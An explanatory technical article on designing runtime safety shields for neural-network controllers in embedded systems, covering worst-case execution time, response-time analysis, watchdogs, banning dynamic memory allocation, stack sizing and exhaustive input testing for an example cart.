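| Data-dependent loops | Some inputs need more passes than others | Fix the maximum number of passes |
| Iterative solvers | The solver repeats until its answer is accurate enough | Solve the problem beforehand or use a formula |
| Caches | Data or instructions sometimes come from slower memory | Keep the shield in memory with a constant access time |
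| Interrupts | Other code takes over the processor partway through | Limit their length and frequency, and count them |
| Floating-point arithmetic | Software routines and unusual values can take longer | Use integers |
| Other cores | A core or accelerator occupies the shared memory bus | Reserve bandwidth or give the shield its own memory |

Even on a simple processor, the time a single instruction takes can vary. According to Mbed's *Cortex-M3 Instruction Set Summary*, a division on the Cortex-M3, a widely used microcontroller core, takes between 2 and 12 clock cycles, depending on the numbers being divided. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers into a 64-bit result takes 3 to 5 cycles. These figures assume that the processor never waits for memory, but the flash memory that stores the program is often too slow to keep up at full clock speed.

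Floating-point arithmetic can make a much larger difference to the guaranteed time limit. In *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020) converted trained networks into plain C code in which every loop runs a fixed number of times. One network, with 24,320 connections, steered a model racing car that needed a new command every 100 milliseconds. They analysed its timing on Patmos, a processor designed for predictable timing, running at 50 MHz. The program was guaranteed to finish within 82.83 milliseconds with fixed-point numbers, which store fractions as scaled integers, but only within 3,235 milliseconds with floating-point numbers. They attribute the higher limit to the difficulty of predicting floating-point execution times. The floating-point program may never take that long, but the analysis could not guarantee that it would meet the 100-millisecond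 deadline.

They also timed the networks on a Raspberry Pi, a small Linux computer, using TensorFlow Lite, a framework for running neural networks. A toy network with nine connections took 0.027 milliseconds on average over a million runs, but its slowest run took 15.10 milliseconds, about 560 times as long. For the racing network, TensorFlow Lite was ten times faster on average than the plain C code (0.096 against 0.98 milliseconds), but its slowest run was longer (2.27 against 1.40 milliseconds). Techniques that speed up the typical run can lengthen the slowest one, which determines whether a shield always meets its deadline.

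Solvers are a particular problem for shields based on control barrier functions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that when a machine's response is not simply proportional to the command, finding the nearest safe command becomes a harder kind of optimization problem, for which a worst-case time is difficult to establish. It adds that the shield can lose its safety guarantee if the answer is late.

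Interference from other cores matters more when a neural network shares the chip. The trade magazine article *Don't Do It* (Electronic Design) warns that a task's worst-case time can change with what else is running, and that AI workloads add memory traffic. The inference engine may therefore slow the shield down even if the two share no code. *Physical AI* lists reserved memory bandwidth and separate real-time controllers as ways to limit this interference.

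### Finding the worst-case execution time

The *worst-case execution time* (WCET) is the longest time a piece of code can take on given hardware, over all inputs and hardware states. The *observed maximum* is only the longest time in a set of measurements. *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008), a survey of methods and tools, points out that no method can find a time limit for every program, since that would require deciding whether any given program ever stops. Programmers avoid this obstacle in real-time programs by limiting the number of passes through each loop and either banning recursion or limiting it to a fixed depth.

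*Static analysis* calculates an upper limit on a program's running time without running it. The tool first reconstructs a graph of the paths through the machine code. It then finds the maximum number of times each loop can repeat, sometimes with the programmer's help, and excludes paths with contradictory conditions. It uses a model of the processor's pipeline and caches to calculate an upper limit on the time each stretch of code can take. Finally, it searches for the combination of path and timing that gives the largest total.

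Once its inputs are integers, the cart's shield is small enough for a rough cycle count by hand. The longest path loads four inputs and one table entry, at 2 cycles each on a Cortex-M3. It then makes seven comparisons at 1 cycle each, each followed by a branch that takes at most 4 cycles. With 4 more cycles for the return, the total is 49 cycles, or about 0.7 microseconds at 72 MHz. The compiler may add instructions and slow flash memory may add waiting time, so finding the real limit would require analysing the final machine code. But the code has no loops, divisions or solver, so little could make that limit much larger.

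More complicated processors make such counting unreliable. Wilhelm and colleagues explain that the time of one instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the state left by earlier instructions. Assuming the slowest outcome at each step does not guarantee a safe total, because a locally slower outcome can make the whole program faster. This can happen on the Motorola ColdFire 5307 when an instruction is missing from the cache. The processor predicts which way a branch will go and fetches instructions in advance. If the instruction is already in the cache, the processor has time to fetch from a wrongly predicted branch, which fills the cache with useless instructions and can delay the program more than the original miss would have. The analysis tool therefore has to follow both the cache hit and the cache miss.

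A static limit is usually higher than the true worst case, because the tool has to allow for combinations that may never occur. It can also be too low if the processor model is wrong or the programmer has set a loop's maximum number of passes too low. Nearly all the tools in the survey by Wilhelm and colleagues analyse a task that runs without interruption, so engineers must account for interrupts separately. They must also repeat the analysis when they change the code or the compiler.

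*Measurement* is easier. Many ARM microcontrollers contain a counter that increases with every clock cycle, and IAR's *Measuring Code Execution Time on ARM Cortex-M MCUs* shows how to read it before and after the code and subtract. The result is accurate for that run, although an interrupt between the two readings inflates it. But tests may never reach the slowest path. If one input in ten million triggers it, a million random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. Even a test with the slowest input can underestimate the worst-case time if the cache is in a favourable state.

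Engineers often add a safety margin to the longest execution time they observe. The Hamburg University of Technology's *Overview on Static Timing Analysis* calls adding a margin, such as 20%, "highly unsafe" because the tests may not have included the worst case. A 20% margin would have been too small for TensorFlow Lite if the tests had covered only a few typical runs.

*Hybrid* methods measure short stretches of code and use static analysis to combine the measurements. *Measurement based timing analysis of applications* (Rieder, 2009) describes tools that analyse the source code, which is independent of the hardware, and measure execution times on the hardware itself. Combining the measurements can reveal a slow path that no test followed from beginning to end. It can still miss the slowest time of an individual stretch if the tests never produced the cache state that causes it.

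The choice of timing analysis depends largely on the processor. The toolmaker AbsInt offers static analysis for a range of ARM processors but recommends a hybrid tool for the Cortex-A53, a more complex core that runs Linux on many small boards (*Static WCET analysis for ARM*). When a strict time limit has to be justified, it is therefore better to run the shield on a simple microcontroller, which is easier to model correctly.

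### Shields with a fixed amount of work

Designers can do most of the work for an optimization-based shield in advance. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) did this at Bosch for an electric motor whose controller needs new voltages every 150 microseconds. The filter keeps the motor's two current components within limits by solving a quadratic program that finds the safe voltages closest to the proposed ones.

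The filter uses a solution computed offline for all relevant combinations of currents, proposed voltages and safety margin, so it doesn't have to run a solver every 150 microseconds. The solution divides these combinations into 127 regions, each with one linear formula for the safe voltages. While the motor runs, the filter only has to find the right region, checking at most 127, and apply its formula.

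On a dSPACE 1007, a computer for developing and testing control systems, the mean computation time ranged from 14.5 to 23.7 microseconds, depending on how early the filter was set to intervene. The reported worst case of 28.04 microseconds is only 18% above the highest mean and leaves nearly 122 microseconds of each period for measuring currents and driving the motor.

The method should have a firm time limit because the number of regions is fixed. Wabersich and colleagues call 28.04 microseconds a theoretical worst case, but they don't name a timing-analysis tool in their account of the experiment, so the figure is weaker evidence than a static analysis of the machine code. The figure would also be different on a small microcontroller. The approach suits machines with few variables. For a simulated chain of five pendulums, with ten state variables, they instead used an online solver, which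 took 3.4 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 milliseconds.

They also tried replacing the exact safety function with a neural network, which does the same amount of arithmetic every time. This makes the timing more regular but weakens the safety guarantee, because the machine may leave the safe region by an amount that depends on the network's error. It also makes the shield rely on a neural network, the kind of component it is meant to guard against.

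The finite-step algorithms of Autenrieb and colleagues handle a single safety constraint without precomputed regions. The first redistributes the correction among the actuators and takes at most one round per actuator. The second gradually increases the correction and checks the points where an actuator reaches or leaves a limit. Each actuator has at most two such points. With 32 actuators, this second algorithm took a median of 0.054 milliseconds in MATLAB, compared with 0.51 to 0.52 milliseconds for two general-purpose solvers.

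Autenrieb and colleagues state that these timings are not worst-case execution times on hardware. They have limited the number of steps, but a time limit also requires analyzing the compiled program, including its floating-point operations and how it handles values such as NaN. Testing alone would not be enough. In their benchmark with 32 actuators, the redistribution method never needed more than 11 rounds on the random problems, but the proven limit is 32. A deadline based on these tests would allow for only about a third of the rounds that the proof permits.

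For a shield, the step limit is still the most useful part of the result. A static analysis tool needs a maximum number of passes for each loop, and a solver that stops when its answer is "accurate enough" doesn't supply one. A designer can stop such a solver after a fixed number of passes, but then needs a safe command for when it hasn't finished.

### MicroSafe-RL: a maximum without a method

MicroSafe-RL is a small C++ shield that weakens a command when a sensor signal strays from its recent average, then clips the result to a fixed range. *Deterministic Sub-Microsecond Safety Layer for Edge AI*, a post by the developer kretski on a forum of the chipmaker NXP, gives the shield's worst-case execution time as 1.18 microseconds on a Cortex-M3 at 72 MHz. Kretski (2026) repeats the figure in the project's description, *MicroSafe-RL*. DREDREG (2026), in a launch post also titled *MicroSafe-RL*,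 gives it as 85 cycles, which comes to 1.18 microseconds at that clock speed.

None of these pages explains how the developer obtained the number. The only mention of hardware cycle counters is in a machine-written summary that a showcase website attached to a second post by DREDREG. If the number came from a cycle counter, it is an observed maximum, or perhaps a single reading. To call it a worst case, the developer would have to show that no other input, execution path or hardware state could take longer.

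There are also reasons to doubt the 1.18-microsecond figure. The published formulas contain at least five multiplications, and the example code uses floating-point numbers. Mbed's list of Cortex-M3 instructions contains no floating-point operations, so each multiplication has to be done in software, which typically takes a few dozen cycles. Eighty-five cycles seems too few for the whole calculation. The project's description also attributes the 1.18 microseconds to a hardware test on an Arduino Uno, which has a different, 8-bit processor. At 16 MHz, that processor completes only 19 cycles in 1.18 microseconds. Kretski's later description, in *MicroSafe-RL*, gives no worst case, only an "observed" time of about 535 nanoseconds.

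The Arduino test produced a more informative figure, an average end-to-end time of 3.2 milliseconds. That is about 2,700 times the claimed computing time, so a faster calculation would hardly change how soon the machine reacts. Because 3.2 milliseconds is an average, a designer could not use it as the reaction delay either.

The developer describes the program as O(1), meaning the number of steps does not grow with the size of the input. This is useful, but it doesn't give a time in microseconds. The program is short, so a static analysis of its machine code should be fairly easy, and publishing one would establish whether the shield always answers in time. For now, the only evidence is the developer's own unexplained figures.

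Measured times are commonly mislabelled as worst-case execution times (WCET). Pearce and colleagues used a proper static analysis for Patmos, but in the same paper they put the heading "WCET" over the longest times they had measured on the Raspberry Pi. Wilhelm and colleagues complained in 2008 that the literature often fails to distinguish worst-case times from estimates of them.

### From execution time to response time

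After finding the worst-case execution time, the designer has to add the time the shield spends waiting. Suppose the cart's shield task, which reads the sensors, checks and converts their values, runs the shield and sends the command, has a worst-case execution time of *C* = 80 microseconds. Less urgent code, such as the inference engine, may switch off interrupts and delay the shield by up to *B* = 20 microseconds. An interrupt that takes *C′* = 10 microseconds can occur once every *T* = 100 microseconds and always has priority over the shield.

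The response time *R* is then

*R* = *C* + *B* + Σ ⌈*R*/*T*⌉ · *C′*

The sum covers every task or interrupt with a higher priority than the shield, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. *R* is on both sides because a longer response leaves time for more interrupts, which make the response longer. The usual way to solve the equation is to start with a low value of *R* and repeat the calculation with each new value until the result stops changing.

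Starting from *R* = 80 + 20 = 100, the formula includes one interrupt and gives 110. A second interrupt can occur within 110 microseconds, so the next result is 120. No third interrupt can occur within 120 microseconds, so the formula gives 120 again. The worst-case response time is therefore 120 microseconds, well within the cart's 1-millisecond allowance.

The order of priorities matters far more than these few microseconds. Suppose the inference engine takes 8 milliseconds of every 10 and has a higher priority than the shield. The equation then gives 9 milliseconds for the shield's response time, 75 times as long, although the shield's code has not changed. The shield should have a higher priority than the network and everything else that can wait.

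The timing calculation is only as accurate as its inputs. If a loose sensor cable triggers an interrupt every 10 microseconds instead of every 100, interrupts take up all the processor's time and the shield never finishes. Designers can prevent this by reading the sensor at fixed times or by disabling an interrupt that arrives too often. A hypervisor, which lets several operating systems share one computer, adds delays that the calculation must also include.

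### When the network or the shield is late

The shield should never wait for the network. A timer starts the cart's shield every 10 milliseconds, and the shield uses the newest complete command in memory. The shield may interrupt the network while the network is writing a command. To keep the shield from reading a command that is part old and part new, the network can write to a spare copy and then switch the two copies in a single step.

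If no new command has arrived, the shield can repeat the last command or replace it with zero, which Xu and colleagues call the *hold* and *zero* policies. The cart's shield can hold the last speed for a few periods, until the command counter shows that the command is stale, and then brake. A drone may need its fallback controller after the first missing command.

The designer must also decide what happens to the late calculation. The system can let it finish and skip the next one, or stop it and restart with new measurements. Restarting gives the network fresher data, but a network that is always slightly too slow will then never produce a command. Neither choice affects the shield's timing, provided that the shield has higher priority than the network.

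A late shield is more serious, because the motor keeps following the last command the shield approved. To guard against this, a watchdog cuts off the motor command and applies the brake unless the shield's program services it in time, usually by writing a particular value to it. The program should service the watchdog only after the shield has completed all its checks and sent its command. If a separate timer interrupt does it instead, the watchdog may not trip until long after the shield has crashed.

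The watchdog's timeout is part of the reaction delay. With a timeout of 12 milliseconds, a shield that crashes just after servicing the watchdog leaves the old command in force for 12 milliseconds instead of 10. If the brake responds as quickly as the drive, the reaction delay becomes 22 milliseconds, and the speed limit at 0.25 m remains about 0.96 m/s. With a timeout of 100 milliseconds, the delay would be 110 milliseconds and the speed limit would fall to 0.80 m/s.

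Many watchdogs restart the microcontroller, and its output pins control nothing while it restarts. The cart therefore needs a brake that a spring applies whenever the control signal disappears. The watchdog should have its own clock, because a watchdog that runs on the processor's clock stops when that clock fails. A *window watchdog* also reacts when the program services it too early, which can happen if a fault makes the program skip some of its work.

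### Are some missed deadlines harmless?

Xu and colleagues prefer to calculate how far missed deadlines can push a machine off its intended path, rather than treat every miss as a failure. They argue that the true worst case on modern hardware is hard to find and extremely rare, so a system designed around it wastes much of its computing power. A late command matters little when the machine is moving steadily but may matter a great deal during an emergency manoeuvre. One tool for their analysis is the *weakly-hard* constraint, which might forbid two misses in a row or require at least nine of every ten commands to arrive on time.

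The argument against planning for the worst case is convincing for the neural controller, because its execution time may be long and irregular and the shield protects the machine when a command is late. It is much less convincing for the shield, because reserving the worst-case time for a small shield wastes little. If the estimate of 120 microseconds were three times the true value, the processor would reserve 80 microseconds too many in every 10 milliseconds, which is less than 1% of its time.

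Some shields are slowest when the machine meets a new danger, so the designer cannot assume that a shield will be late only at harmless moments. The filter by Mestres and colleagues, for example, needs its slower search when the set of active constraints changes, which can happen as a machine approaches another obstacle.

A shield can tolerate a missed deadline if the designer allows for it in the reaction delay. If the cart's shield may miss one period but never two in a row, the delay rises from 20 to 30 milliseconds, and the speed limit at 0.25 m falls from 0.96 to 0.94 m/s. This reduction is small, and tolerating a miss may let the designer use a cheaper processor. But the designer still has to either show by worst-case analysis that two misses never occur in a row or add a watchdog that stops the cart if they do.

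## Why is dynamic memory allocation ruled out, and what replaces it?

A shield that requests memory while it runs may get none or wait an unpredictable time for it. Code called the allocator supplies this memory from the *heap*, an area that many parts of a program usually share. In C, a program requests a block with malloc and returns it with free. The alternative is *static allocation*, in which developers fix the size and location of all memory before the program runs.

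### How a heap can fail

A simple allocator keeps a list of free blocks. When the program requests 100 bytes, the allocator searches the list until it finds a block at least that large, allocates 100 bytes from it and leaves the rest on the list. When the program frees a block, the allocator puts it back on the list and merges it with any adjacent free blocks.

The search time depends on the length of the list, which depends on all the memory the program has requested and returned since it started. If the list begins with 500 blocks that are too small, and checking each one takes 10 clock cycles, the search takes 5,000 cycles, or about 69 microseconds at 72 MHz. That is roughly a hundred times as long as the cart's shield needs for its whole check. If the shield interrupts the inference engine in the middle of a memory request, most allocators also make the shield wait until that request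 is complete, even though the shield has the higher priority.

The heap can also run out. If a logging routine fails to return 16 bytes once a minute, a heap with 100,000 free bytes lasts just over four days, so a one-day test would miss the leak. After that, malloc returns a null pointer, an address that means "no memory", to whichever part of the program makes the next request, and if that part is the shield, it can only brake.

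Fragmentation makes requests fail even when enough memory is free. Suppose a 1,000-byte heap is full of five 200-byte blocks, A to E, and the program returns B and D:

```
| A: 200 | free: 200 | C: 200 | free: 200 | E: 200 |
```

There are now 400 free bytes, but a request for 300 fails because neither gap is large enough. The allocator cannot move C to close the gaps, because the program would still use C's old address. If the program had returned B and C instead, the allocator would have merged them into one 400-byte block and the request would have succeeded. Success therefore depends on the order of all earlier requests and returns, and no test can cover every order.

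### What the coding rules forbid

The MISRA rules for C contain two bans. SciTools' *MISRA C 2025* lists both as "required" in the current edition, which means a project must follow them unless it formally documents and justifies an exception. Holzmann's *The Power of Ten* presents and explains a shorter set of ten rules for safety-critical code, which came from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). *The Ravenscar and Jorvik Profiles*, part of the Ada Reference Manual, defines Ravenscar, a restricted form of the Ada programming language for programs with several tasks.

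| Rule | Wording | Status | Allocation at start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISRA C:2025, Directive 4.12 | "Dynamic memory allocation shall not be used" | Required | Forbidden |
| MISRA C:2025, Rule 21.3 | Functions in <stdlib.h> that allocate or free memory "shall not be used" | Required | Forbidden |
| Holzmann's third rule | "Do not use dynamic memory allocation after initialization" | In experimental use at JPL when Holzmann wrote | Allowed |
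| Ada's Ravenscar profile | No_Implicit_Heap_Allocations, No_Task_Allocators, No_Protected_Type_Allocators | Binding on programs that select the profile | Allowed for ordinary data |

Rule 21.3 covers only the standard C functions, such as malloc and free. Directive 4.12 is broader, and MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 D4.12* applies its reasoning to third-party allocators. MathWorks justifies the ban by citing programming errors, such as using a block after freeing it. Holzmann also gives that reason, but puts the unpredictable behaviour of allocators first.

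Ravenscar allows some heap allocation, despite its reputation for strictness. It forbids implicit heap use, where a language feature allocates memory without the programmer asking for it, and it forbids creating tasks and protected objects (data that several tasks can share safely) on the heap. But it omits the No_Allocators restriction, so a program may still explicitly request heap memory for ordinary data, even long after start-up. Jorvik, a newer and looser profile, drops the ban on implicit heap use. AdaCore's *Predefined Profiles* explains that removing the ban does not affect timing analysis of the tasks and that developers can add it back.

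Ada developers who want to ban dynamic allocation completely can follow AdaCore's *Traditional Static Allocation Policy (DYN02)*, which adds the No_Allocators restriction. AdaCore's *Minimal Dynamic Allocation Policy (DYN04)* instead enforces Holzmann's rule. It forbids allocating memory inside subprograms, so allocation can happen only at start-up, and it forbids freeing memory at any time.

There is a good case for allowing allocation at start-up. The machine is not moving yet, so a slow search for free memory does no harm, and memory that the program never frees cannot leave gaps. According to Escher Technologies' *Dynamic Memory Allocation in Critical Embedded Systems*, developers can treat a shortage at this stage much like a failed power-on self-test. Start-up allocation helps programs whose memory needs depend on their configuration, but a shield gains little from it because its number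 of sensors and actuators is normally fixed. It also leaves an allocator in the program that later code could call by mistake.

### Static arrays and fixed-size pools

Most of the cart's data can go into variables and arrays of fixed size. The speed-limit table never changes, so it can stay in flash memory with the program. The measurements, the two copies of the network's command and the counters need only a few dozen bytes of working memory. If the total is too large for the chip, the build fails, so the developer finds the problem before the cart runs.

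If two calls of a function use the same static array at the same time, each can overwrite the other's results. Only the cart's timer should therefore start the shield, and a second rail needs its own copy of the data.

Some data is needed only temporarily, such as diagnostic records waiting for a slower task to send them to a display. A *fixed-size pool* stores such data without a heap. The developer reserves, say, eight 32-byte blocks, and the program keeps a list of the free ones. Taking a block means removing the first one from the list, which always takes the same few steps. Any free block fits any record, so fragmentation cannot make a request fail, though a 20-byte record leaves 12 bytes of its block unused.

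A pool can still run out of blocks, so the designer has to calculate its size. If the shield writes one record every 10 milliseconds and the slower task clears each record within 50 milliseconds, no more than six can be waiting at once, so eight blocks are enough. If a fault stops the slower task and the pool fills up, the shield should drop new records and keep running.

Graves recommends pools and other specialized allocators for fault-tolerant systems in *Dynamic Memory Allocation*, but a strict reviewer may still count a pool as dynamic allocation under Directive 4.12. For records that leave in the order they arrived, a ring buffer avoids this objection because it is just an array that the program fills from start to end and then reuses from the start.

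### How deep can the stack get?

The *stack* holds the local variables and return addresses of running functions. Each function takes a fixed amount of space, called its frame, when it starts and releases it when it ends. The last function to start is always the first to end, so allocation needs no search for free space and leaves no gaps. But the stack can overflow if it is too small, so a program without a heap can still run out of memory, according to AdaCore's static allocation policy.

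Developers can calculate the maximum depth *D* of a function *f* from its own frame and the deepest function it calls:

*D*(*f*) = frame(*f*) + max *D*(*g*), over all functions *g* that *f* calls

Suppose the cart's main task has a stack frame of 40 bytes. It first calls a sensor routine (24 bytes), which calls a bus driver (48 bytes). After both have returned, it calls the shield (16 bytes). The first path needs 40 + 24 + 48 = 112 bytes and the second needs 40 + 16 = 56, so the task needs at most 112 bytes of stack. The two totals aren't added together because the shield reuses the space freed when the sensor routine returned.

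Interrupt handlers also need stack space. An interrupt can occur when the task is using the most stack, and a more urgent interrupt can then preempt the first. Interrupts of equal priority cannot preempt each other, so the developer adds only the stack use of the deepest handler at each priority level. If the task needs 112 bytes and there are two priority levels whose deepest handlers take 64 and 80 bytes, including the registers the processor saves, the stack needs 112 + 64 + 80 = 256 bytes.

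This calculation fails if a function can call itself, directly or through others, because the chain of calls then has no fixed length. Holzmann's first rule and MISRA Rule 17.2 both forbid recursion. MISRA Rule 18.8 also forbids variable-length arrays, which make the size of a frame depend on the data. Holzmann's ninth rule forbids function pointers, which choose the function to call at run time, partly because an analysis tool may then be unable to rule out recursion. The frame sizes should come from the final compiled program, since a compiler that merges two functions changes their frames.

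Developers can check the calculated stack depth by filling the stack with a known pattern, running the program and finding the deepest byte that has changed. As with timing, an untested path may go deeper. A margin above the calculated depth takes little memory, but the layout of memory also matters. On ARM microcontrollers the stack grows downwards, and if variables lie below it, an overflow silently overwrites them. If the stack lies at the bottom of working memory, an overflow instead reaches addresses with no memory behind them, which triggers a hardware fault that can stop the machine.

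### Finding hidden allocations

A program can use the heap even if the word malloc appears nowhere in its source code. Common cases in C and C++ are:

| Feature | When it uses the heap | Replacement in a shield |
|---|---|---|
| std::vector and std::string | When the contents outgrow the available space | Arrays of fixed size |
| std::function | When the stored function carries too much data to fit inside the object | A direct function call |
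| Exceptions | Usually when the program throws one | Error codes |
| printf and strtod with fractions | In some C libraries, including the widely used newlib | Integers, with text output left to another task |
| xTaskCreate in FreeRTOS, a small operating system | When it creates a task | xTaskCreateStatic, which uses memory the developer supplies |

The most dangerous heap allocations are the rare ones, because tests can miss them. A vector may have enough space in every test and allocate more only when an unusual number of obstacles appears. Exceptions also use the heap, and they do so when something else has already gone wrong.

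Source-code checkers find only some heap calls. The tool in MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 Rule 21.3* flags five standard functions by name: malloc, calloc, realloc, aligned_alloc and free. It cannot flag calls inside a library that developers have only in compiled form. Developers can also install *allocation hooks*, functions that the system calls at every heap request, and count the requests during a test. The count includes requests made inside compiled libraries, but only on code paths that the test runs.

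Linking without an allocator gives stronger evidence. The linker, which joins compiled code and libraries into one program, normally adds malloc from the C library without a warning if anything refers to it. Developers can configure it to redirect every reference to malloc to a function that does not exist, so the build fails if any path could call malloc, tested or not. They have to do the same for free, the other standard allocation functions and C++'s operator new. If the inference engine needs a heap, the shield and its libraries have to pass this check as a separate program.

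The check misses an allocator with an unfamiliar name, such as a library's internal allocator. For a small shield, a developer can find these by listing every function in the linked program and accounting for each. The cart's check makes no function calls, so the list is short.

### What a heap cost on an ESP32-S3

*Extracting exact Lie derivatives without backpropagation* (Kamaldar, 2026) compares safety filters with and without a heap on the same chip. In these filters, the control barrier function *h* is a small neural network, so the filter must calculate *h* and its rates of change from the network in every cycle.

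Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate these rates, stores the results of every layer and then works backwards through them, so deeper networks need more memory. Kamaldar's compiler instead generates C++ code that uses *dual numbers*. Each number carries a second number, its rate of change, through the network. The program needs only the current layer and the previous one, so it can overwrite everything earlier. But it needs one pass for the machine's own motion and another for each actuator command.

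Kamaldar first tested a filter that keeps a simulated vehicle, represented by a bicycle model, in its lane by limiting acceleration and steering. The filter's network has four inputs, two layers of 32 neurons and one output, and its 1,249 weights take up about 5 kilobytes of flash. Running it takes 552 bytes of memory, of which 512 store two 4-byte numbers for each neuron in two neighbouring layers of 32, and 40 are used by function calls.

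Kamaldar compared four programs. The sequential version makes its three passes in turn, and the shared version combines them. The other two use backpropagation, one with static arrays and one that requests memory from the heap on every call. After 16 untimed warm-up calls, each program processed the same 1,000 random states on an ESP32-S3, a dual-core microcontroller, at 240 MHz. A cycle counter timed each call with interrupts enabled. The times below cover a complete filter step, including the search for the nearest safe command.

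| Bicycle filter | Working memory (bytes) | Of which heap (bytes) | Median step (µs) | Longest observed step (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual numbers, sequential | 552 | 0 | 98.18 | 105.48 |
| Dual numbers, shared | 1,112 | 0 | 62.73 | 70.00 |
| Backpropagation, static arrays | 536 | 0 | 49.00 | 56.25 |
| Backpropagation, heap | 1,144 | 816 | 144.65 | 152.62 |

The heap version made 11 requests per call and took nearly three times as long as the static one. The difference is about 8.7 microseconds per request, which includes the effect of any other differences between the two programs. Allocation hooks recorded no heap use in the other three versions or in the mathematical library functions they call.

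Static backpropagation was the fastest and, for this network, also used the least memory. Dual numbers use less memory in deeper networks. In a test with 2, 4 and 8 layers of 32 neurons, the sequential dual-number version used 552 bytes at every depth, while static backpropagation used 536, 824 and 1,368 bytes. Kamaldar also tested filters for an oscillator and an inverted pendulum. The longest observed step of any compiler-generated dual-number version was 522 microseconds, for the pendulum.

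Interrupts caused most of the variation in time. For the sequential bicycle filter, calculating the safety constraint took a median of 97.00 microseconds. The longest time was 97.30 microseconds with interrupts disabled and 103.19 with them enabled. The operating system's timer interrupts the processor 100 times a second, so it would interrupt only about ten of the 1,000 calls. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth were off, and a product that uses them would have more interrupts.

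Kamaldar did no static timing analysis, so the 105.48 microseconds is only an observed maximum. The warm-up calls may also have let the processor copy the weights from flash into its faster cache. A neural controller running between filter steps could push them out again and make the next step slower. Kamaldar also compiled the code with an option that lets the compiler assume NaN and infinity never occur, and a shield should avoid that option. The code compiles without it, but Kamaldar did not time that version.

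The measurements also do not show that the filters keep a machine safe. Kamaldar did not certify the trained networks as valid control barrier functions, and tested the filters' control only in simulation. In a check of the pendulum over a wide range of speeds, no torque within the motor's limits could meet the filter's constraint at 1,797 of the 25,036 grid points that satisfied the safety conditions. The study is good evidence that a filter of this size can run without a heap, but a designer would still need a verified *h* and a proven time limit.

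### Do constant-time allocators solve the problem?

Some allocators avoid the long search. The best known is TLSF ("two-level segregated fit"), which Masmano, Ripoll and colleagues describe in *Implementation of a constant-time dynamic storage allocator*. It keeps separate lists for blocks of different size ranges and records in a few machine words which lists have a free block. The processor can then find the right list with a fixed number of instructions, however many free blocks there are. Masmano and colleagues report a response time of under 200 instructions on an x86 processor. *rlsf*, a TLSF implementation in Rust, took 260 to 320 cycles on an STM32F401 microcontroller, which is less than 4 microseconds at that chip's top speed of 84 MHz.

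A delay that short and regular would fit easily into the cart's 1-millisecond allowance, so the objection to a heap's search time does not apply to TLSF. Kamaldar's measurements are consistent with this. The ESP32-S3's standard software already uses an allocator based on TLSF, and with interrupts disabled, the heap version's longest constraint calculation took only 0.5% more time than the median. But the test was easy, because every call probably requested the same blocks in the same order.

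Even timing has one exception, which is enlarging an existing block. Docs.rs' *tlsf 1.0.0*, which documents another Rust version, notes that this can require copying the block's contents, which takes longer for larger blocks.

TLSF does not remove the other two dangers. It cannot supply memory that another part of the program has failed to return, and although it keeps fragmentation low in practice, it cannot move blocks to close gaps. *TAOCP 2.5 Exercise 42*, from Donald Knuth's textbook *The Art of Computer Programming*, gives a 1975 worst-case result by J. M. Robson for "best fit", the method that always picks the smallest free block that is large enough. If a program never holds more than *n* units of memory at once, in blocks of at most *m* units, best fit can need nearly *m* times *n* units to guarantee that every request succeeds. TLSF only approximates best fit, so the result does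 not apply to it exactly, but a designer would need a similar worst-case calculation for it.

*Upper Bounds for Dynamic Memory Allocation* (Hasan, Chen and colleagues, 2010) derives limits on total memory use and searches for the request patterns that cause the most fragmentation. But to use such a limit, the designer must know the largest blocks the program can request and how much memory it can hold at once. A designer who knows this about a shield can simply reserve the memory in static arrays.

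### Why the shield needs its own memory

Many inference engines for microcontrollers also avoid the heap. TensorFlow Lite Micro uses an *arena*, a single array that the developer reserves in advance. At start-up, the engine divides the arena among the network's layers. It gives the same bytes to several layers if their results are never needed at the same time, so the arena's contents change constantly while the network runs.

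Storing the shield's few dozen bytes in the same arena would expose them to errors in the engine. The arena's fixed size does not stop the engine from writing past the end of one layer's results and overwriting whatever comes next. Suppose such an error changes the cart's stored distance from 250 to 2,500 millimetres. The shield would then look up a limit of 3.12 m/s instead of 0.96 m/s and let through a command that drives the cart into the stop. Its code would run correctly, and its range checks would not catch the error, because 2,500 is a valid distance.

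With a shared arena, developers would also have to recheck the shield's memory after every network update, because larger layers change the layout. If the new network did not fit, the engine would fail to start and could leave the shield without memory too. Hardware that restricts which code can write to each memory region can't protect the shield's data if the engine needs write access to the same region. The shield's variables and stack should therefore have their own fixed region, and the inference engine should never receive a pointer to it. The engine needs to write only its proposed command and counter, in a small separate area that the shield reads and checks.

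## Can a shield be tested on every possible input?

Developers can test a shield on every possible input if they keep the number of input bits small, because each extra bit doubles the number of cases. A computer that runs 100 million tests a second can try every value of one 32-bit input in 43 seconds, but it would need about 5,800 years to try every combination of two 32-bit inputs.

Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025) compared 13 mathematical libraries in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*. They tested functions of one 32-bit number, such as the sine, on all of the nearly 4.3 billion finite values, so the largest error they found is the true maximum. They could not test every input for functions of two numbers, such as powers, so they searched for bad cases, and the true maximum may be larger than the largest error they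 found.

### Counting the cart's inputs

The cart's shield takes three inputs: a distance, a measured speed and a proposed command. Three 32-bit numbers have 2⁹⁶ possible combinations, but the shield needs far less precision. The distance fits into 12 bits, as whole millimetres from 0 to 4,095. The speed and the command fit into 10 bits each, as multiples of 8 mm/s from −4,096 to 4,088 mm/s.

| Inputs to the cart's shield | Bits | Time at 100 million tests a second |
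|---|---|---|
| Three 32-bit numbers | 96 | 25 trillion years |
| Distance in steps of 1 mm, speed and command in steps of 1 mm/s | 38 | 46 minutes |
| Distance in steps of 1 mm, speed and command in steps of 8 mm/s | 32 | 43 seconds |
| The same, with a two-bit stale-command counter | 34 | 3 minutes |

The program has to round in the safe direction, so it rounds the distance down, the measured speed away from zero and the command towards zero. The cart may therefore run up to 8 mm/s slower than the speed the network outputs, which is less than 1% at 0.96 m/s.

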